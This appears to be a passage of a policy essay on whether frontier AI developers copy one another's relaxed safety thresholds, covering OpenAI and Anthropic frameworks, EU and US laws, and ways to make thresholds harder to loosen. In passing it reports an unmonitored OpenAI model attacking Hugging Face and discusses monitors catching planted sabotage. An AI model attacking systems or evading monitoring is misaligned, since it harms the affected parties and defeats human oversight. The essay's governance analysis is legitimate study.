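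In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Once employees can connect it to their own tools and files, OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. IT之家 reported that staff could now stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of giving the order.

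By then OpenAI had reversed at least one apparent relaxation after only about seven months. In February it had defended a narrow reading under which GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards against misalignment. For Astra, it required an alignment evaluation that could block use even inside the company, and it monitored the model's use of tools for unauthorised actions.

The reversal was in OpenAI's practice, however. A company can abandon a practice more easily than a written rule, and nobody outside may notice. OpenAI had not announced that it would return persuasion to the Preparedness Framework or remove the escape clause. The revision it promised in August will be better evidence than its pauses. If the new text drops the duty to halt at Critical, or lets OpenAI match a rival's safeguards instead of exceeding them, the fear that relaxation spreads will look much more reasonable.

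### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies in 2025. If other companies copied Anthropic's change, some of those conditions should have disappeared or turned into goals. For three of OpenAI's main competitors, the evidence doesn't show whether this has happened:

| Developer | An example of what its framework required in 2025 | Revision since February 2026 | Direction |
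|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal approval of a safety case before general release of a model at a critical capability level | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta | Stop developing a model at the "critical" risk level, and don't release one at the "high" level | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| xAI | Models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in a set of tests | Unconfirmed | Unclear |

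A new version number doesn't indicate whether a framework became stricter or weaker, as Anthropic's nine versions showed. Each company could also relax its framework in a different way. Meta would have to weaken a duty to stop, whereas xAI could raise a permitted rate or choose easier test questions. Anyone who counts only abandoned pause commitments would miss such changes by xAI.

So Williams and Freund's prediction has had only one proper test, and OpenAI's conduct since February doesn't support it. Nine months is also a short time to judge it. OpenAI added its escape clause six months after Anthropic did, and a company that wanted to follow version 3.0 might wait until one of its own models came close to a burdensome threshold.

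### Laws that loosen and laws that tighten

Lawmakers have both loosened and tightened AI rules. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for another, a delay of a year. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

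The delay could become a precedent. One reason for it was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and if they are still unfinished in late 2027, somebody will probably make the same argument again. But a second delay would need another vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states, whereas an AI company can change its framework without asking anyone. The postponement is also weak evidence about frontier thresholds, because separate European rules cover general-purpose models such as Astra.

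New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Whether it tightens or relaxes the rules depends on the baseline. It is stricter than having no state law, but weaker than the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the text closer to California's SB 53.

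Illinois has an audit law. Audits address a weakness that Williams and Freund found in Anthropic's version 3.0, under which the company mostly sets its own goals and grades itself on them. They also note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Voluntary commitments can therefore become law, just as a relaxation might spread from one company to another.

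Lawmakers can also restore a risk category that a company has dropped. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 addressed several sets of rules, including the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers are supposed to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which covers the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion or deception. This overlaps heavily with the category that OpenAI removed in 2025. European officials have therefore partly reversed the removal, although OpenAI did not reverse it in its own framework.

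### Contagion or a common cause

Several companies could relax their thresholds in the same year without influencing one another. Suppose competition is fierce in half of all years and mild in the rest. Each developer has an 80% chance of relaxing a threshold in a fierce year and a 20% chance in a mild one, and decides without looking at the others. On average, a developer relaxes a threshold in half of all years. But in years when one particular developer relaxes a threshold, a second one does so 68% of the time, because those years are more likely to be fierce.

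The first developer's decision causes none of the rise from 50% to 68%, although an outsider who saw only those two figures might conclude that one developer's relaxation leads another to relax. In a fierce year, the second developer would still have relaxed with a probability of 80% if the first had held firm. A regulator can reasonably use the 68% to predict what the second developer will do, but the first shouldn't count any of the rise as a harm of its own decision.

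To distinguish contagion from competitive pressure alone, researchers would need to compare developers under similar pressure, some of which had seen a rival relax its thresholds and some of which hadn't. Nobody can do this properly with about a dozen developers who all watch each other. The developers' stated reasons are weaker evidence. A company that writes "Anthropic no longer promises this" provides evidence of contagion, while one that writes "we would fall behind" could be responding only to competition.

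A common cause explains OpenAI's record better than copying Anthropic does. Two of OpenAI's relaxations came in 2025, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began before version 3.0. The escape clause is the most likely to have been copied, because OpenAI was borrowing other parts of Anthropic's policy at the time. But both companies had the same reason to want such a clause, since new competitors were releasing strong models with fewer safeguards.

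Competitive pressure makes developers more likely to relax safety thresholds, but evidence of danger can outweigh it. OpenAI paused training in August and September even though it still had competitors. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it acknowledged that the September pause had put it at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

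Caution might also spread between developers. About two months after OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models. Anyone who infers contagion whenever one relaxation follows another should infer it here too. A common cause is again possible, since both companies' models were improving quickly and both companies were worried about losing control of them.

Version 3.0 could also spread weaker safeguards without anyone lowering a safeguard already in place, which would make the change hard to see. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Two equally advanced companies that both followed the old rule would stay at the high level, because neither would give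 the other a reason to come down. Under the new rule, they would both stay at the low level, each waiting for the other to go higher. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective protections at a similar cost. That promise would raise Anthropic's protections if a competitor went first, but no developer would go first if they all copied the policy.

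### Do only incidents reverse a relaxation?

OpenAI's tightening counts against the idea that safeguards only get weaker. But the tightening began after a serious security failure, and the 11-day pause followed another. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then made monitoring compulsory. Perhaps companies relax their safeguards, or fail to strengthen them, until something goes wrong.

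Developers appear to have sometimes restricted or delayed their work without a security incident prompting them. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its test results, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. Astra had played no part in the attack a few weeks earlier, although OpenAI might have reacted less strongly if the attack hadn't happened. Anthropic's six-week delay is a clearer example because, according to InfoCom, the company said it made the decision independently of any security incident.

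Even if most corrections do need an incident, the colleagues in the biology-test case aren't necessarily right. In the earlier calculation, the move to 70% had a net value of −0.25 when each of the five steps had a 50% chance, and about +2.9 if the company caught half of all slides before they did any damage. If the company caught that half only after an incident with a loss of 40, a fifth of the loss from the catastrophe, the net value would fall to about +2.25, which still favors the developer. The loss from the incident would have to be around 184, almost as large as the loss from the catastrophe, to reduce the net value to zero.

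Cybersecurity incidents are often serious enough to make developers change their practices without being catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led OpenAI to change its practices but did far less harm than the disasters OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. There might be no such warning before a biological attack. Novices who are getting dangerously close to making a biological weapon could fail unnoticed for years, and the first incident anyone notices could be the attack the threshold was meant to prevent.

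## How a threshold can be changed without starting a slide

People who favour a first step often say that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. Volokh replies in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, on his law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the "we" who take the first step may not be the "we" who decide on the next one. The managers who approve a trigger of 70% in the biology-test case may sincerely intend to refuse 90%. But in two years other managers may be deciding, or the same managers may have a finished model waiting for release. A stopping point therefore needs something to keep it in place after the people who set it have left or changed their minds.

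A constitution can do this for a country. In Volokh's example, a right to own guns makes registration easier to accept. He cautions that the right reassures people only to the extent that they trust the courts. He adds that it may also change attitudes, until voters or judges want even more protection for gun owners and undo the registration law. A permanent rule against exempting any model that gives novices real help could likewise make the colleagues more willing to accept 70%. Over time, though, staff might come to see any skill in biology as suspect and move the trigger back down.

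A company has no courts to enforce such a rule against its own board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same procedure applies to loosening and tightening the policy, and the board can change that procedure too. Several measures could make a company's threshold harder to change, though each has drawbacks.

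### Naming the evidence in advance

A rule allowing the company to raise the biology trigger only on the basis of good results from novice trials would also block the precedent mechanism, because the company would have settled on the acceptable reason before it had a model to release. A manager who later cited competitors would be giving a reason that isn't allowed under the framework.

A company that specifies its tests in advance can't foresee all the useful evidence. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A company could instead fix the question the evidence must answer and the result that would count as failure, and leave the choice of test open. It would still have to judge whether a new test answers the question.

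OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until their ability to monitor models reaches "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

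Unlike a biology test, a limit on a general score also covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he doesn't know what they will be.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as human abilities grow and confidence in safety methods increases. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. In a commentary on the post with the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

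An adjustable limit can still restrain a developer if the condition for adjusting it might not be met. Suppose developers agree not to lower a threshold below 0.70 until their monitors catch 95 of every 100 planted sabotage attempts. If the monitors catch only 80, the limit stays where it is, however confident the developers feel. Confidence alone is a much weaker condition, since it can grow just because nothing has gone wrong lately, as it did at NASA before the *Challenger* launch.

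But OpenAI has not given the details that would answer Downes. Pachocki set no initial limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take "some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. For now, developers would have to judge for themselves where the limit lies, whether they have reached it and whether their safeguards are good enough to go beyond it.

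The measurements are also a problem. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

Letting the limits rise with human abilities could itself start a slide if those abilities include what people can do with AI's help, because each new model would justify a higher limit for the next. The baseline would then move as it does under an exception based on marginal risk.

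A shared limit would at least weaken the argument that a careful developer falls behind its rivals, and this is one reason OpenAI wants one. But a single bad decision to raise the limit would then apply to every developer at once.

### Who has to agree

A board can also require more votes to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. Suppose the nine-member board that went from allowing an exception to having no threshold had needed seven votes to relax a rule and five to strengthen one. The exception would have received six votes and failed, so the board would never have reached the second vote. If the board had already dropped the threshold, the six members who wanted it back could have restored it.

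The higher bar also gives safety staff who have lost influence a better chance of stopping the next change. But the six members who wanted the exception may have been right about its benefits. A company that knows it will struggle to loosen a rule may also hesitate to tighten one, or may set its triggers high from the start. It could reduce this problem by giving each new threshold a trial year before the higher bar applies. Staff might still be reluctant to report that a model had crossed a threshold that was so hard to change.

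Outside approval blocks the mechanisms that work on insiders, such as launch-day pressure and each team's wish for an exemption that another team got. Anthropic has adopted a limited form of it by letting the trust veto decisions that rely heavily on the risk from rivals. But Anthropic judges which decisions those are, and the board could remove the veto against the trust's advice, since it only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy. The trust's best protection is probably its part in choosing the board.

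A company could not remove a legal requirement in this way. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block them, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. OpenAI instead proposes that developers agree on the limits among themselves.

Outside approval takes time, and reviewers need the same information the company has. Mowshowitz doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that audits will have much force, and says that the evaluators now working inside AI companies haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised. Legislators can also weaken a rule, as New York's did before the RAISE Act took effect, but they have to persuade more people than a company's board does.

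Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would be a very firm stopping point, but it would prevent developers from acting on good evidence about safety unless Congress repealed it.

### Relaxations that expire

The developer could raise the biology trigger to 70% for one year, after which it would return to 50% unless the developer renewed the change. An expiry date works against people's tendency to treat an existing rule as the right one, because those who want to keep 70% have to make their case again and nobody has to campaign to restore the old rule.

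Automatic expiry can make an early change worth more. In the earlier example, waiting a year for trial results was worth 7. Raising the trigger immediately was worth 7.75 if the company had a 50% chance of restoring the old trigger after bad results. If automatic expiry increased that chance to 90%, raising the trigger immediately would be worth 9.55.

Those figures apply only if the company can return to the old threshold. Letting the change expire doesn't recall published model weights or rehire a team. The company would have to maintain the old safeguards throughout the year, which might use up much of the money it hoped to save. Customers would also find it harder to plan.

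Renewal can become a formality too, and a temporary relaxation that is renewed automatically year after year is in effect permanent. The company could require new evidence for each renewal, but it would still have to decide what counts as new.

### Counting from the original text

Suppose managers can raise a trigger by up to five percentage points without asking the board. Four five-point increases would take it from 50% to 70% without a board vote. If the company measured every change from the original 50%, the second increase would need the board's approval. This protects against people's habit of ignoring small changes.

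Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and recording how it differs from the previous one. To see how far version 3.4 is from version 1.0, a reader has to combine the entries, and some don't help much. The entry for 3.0, the largest change, is two sentences and a link to an explanation. Anthropic also decides which differences to list, and it left the wider escape clause out of the entry for 2.0.

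Comparing every new threshold with the first version can make a sensible correction look like a betrayal if the first version was poor. A company could avoid this by justifying the whole difference from the original, as well as the latest change.

Anthropic makes such a comparison easier for its Roadmap. It keeps old Roadmaps online and must discuss any changed or missed goals in its Risk Reports. It also aims not to lower goals "simply because" it missed them, but this leaves a lot to its own judgement, since a company that misses a goal has usually learned something and can cite that as its reason for lowering the goal. This aim covers only the Roadmap's goals, so it would not stop Anthropic from relaxing the thresholds in the policy itself.

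The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that don't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

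These duties make it harder to relax a rule unnoticed, and critics can quote a published reason when the developer later offers a different one. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, doesn't need anyone's approval, and can publish its justification after the change has taken effect. Publishing a bad reason may even set a precedent. If nobody challenges "our competitors already do this", the developer will find it easier to use again.

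SB 53 might not require Anthropic to justify a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that matters most, if the company's compliance framework stayed the same. Anthropic says in the policy that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Mowshowitz complains that the company therefore has one document for the law and another "for real".

### A safeguard in exchange

A developer can also pair each relaxation with a new safeguard. If the biology trigger rises to 70%, for example, the money saved on models below it could pay for closer monitoring of customers' questions about dangerous pathogens. The safeguards team would then keep its budget and be as able to oppose the next change as it was this one. Managers would also be less tempted to relax a threshold just to save money.

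It is hard to decide whether the exchange is fair. The Risk Reports that Anthropic offered in place of its pause commitment may help outsiders see a danger, but they protect people from it only if somebody acts on them. A better exchange would reduce the same harm that the relaxation increases, using a safeguard that the company wasn't already planning to add.

Anthropic has accepted a looser duty of this sort. When its safeguards differ from those it described in a Risk Report, it must disclose any noteworthy difference and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic decides which differences are noteworthy and how much extra risk is significant.

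### Should the biology trigger rise to 70%?

The developer and the colleagues can now settle their dispute by answering the same questions. The invented answers below use the earlier break-even rule, with a loss of 200 if the company slides all the way to releasing a dangerous model:

| Question | Answers that support 70% | Answers that support keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|
| What is the slope mechanism? | The safeguards team could lose its budget, but the company has guaranteed it for two years | The team lost half its people after the last change, and its budget has no guarantee |
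| What is the added probability? | About 1 percentage point | About 5 percentage points |
| Where is the stopping point? | At 70%: trials found no useful help for novices below it, and an outside reviewer must approve anything higher | Nowhere: the developer chose 70% because its newest model scores 68% |
| Can the company reverse the change? | Yes: it expires after a year, and staff can still run the old safeguards | Only on paper, because rebuilding the team would take a year |
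| What would keeping 50% cost? | 10, from delays and false alarms | 10, from delays and false alarms |
| What direct harm should it expect from 70%? | 2 | 4 |
| Net value of raising the trigger | 10 − 2 − 2 = +6 | 10 − 4 − 10 = −4 |

Given the first set of answers, the developer should raise the trigger. The colleagues' warning was still useful if it led the company to guarantee the budget and add the expiry date. To make the case against the proposal now, the colleagues would have to show that it adds more than 4 percentage points to the chance of a slide.

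With the second set, the developer should keep 50%, and calling the objection a fallacy would not answer it. The colleagues have identified a mechanism that has operated at the same company before. Their estimate of 5 points is rough, but the developer would have to show that the true figure is below 3. It can't justify the change by pointing to the burden of false alarms, because that is the same in both columns.

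Guaranteeing the team's budget might halve the added probability to 2.5 points, which would bring the net value to +1. That is too close to zero to rely on when the direct harm is also a guess. The developer would do better to run the novice trials on models it hasn't released and keep the old trigger until it has the results.

If the trials show that models scoring below 70% give novices no useful help, the developer can guarantee the budget, arrange the outside review and propose the change again. If they show that a model scoring 60% does help novices, the colleagues no longer need a slippery slope argument to oppose the change, because a trigger of 70% would itself let a dangerous model through.
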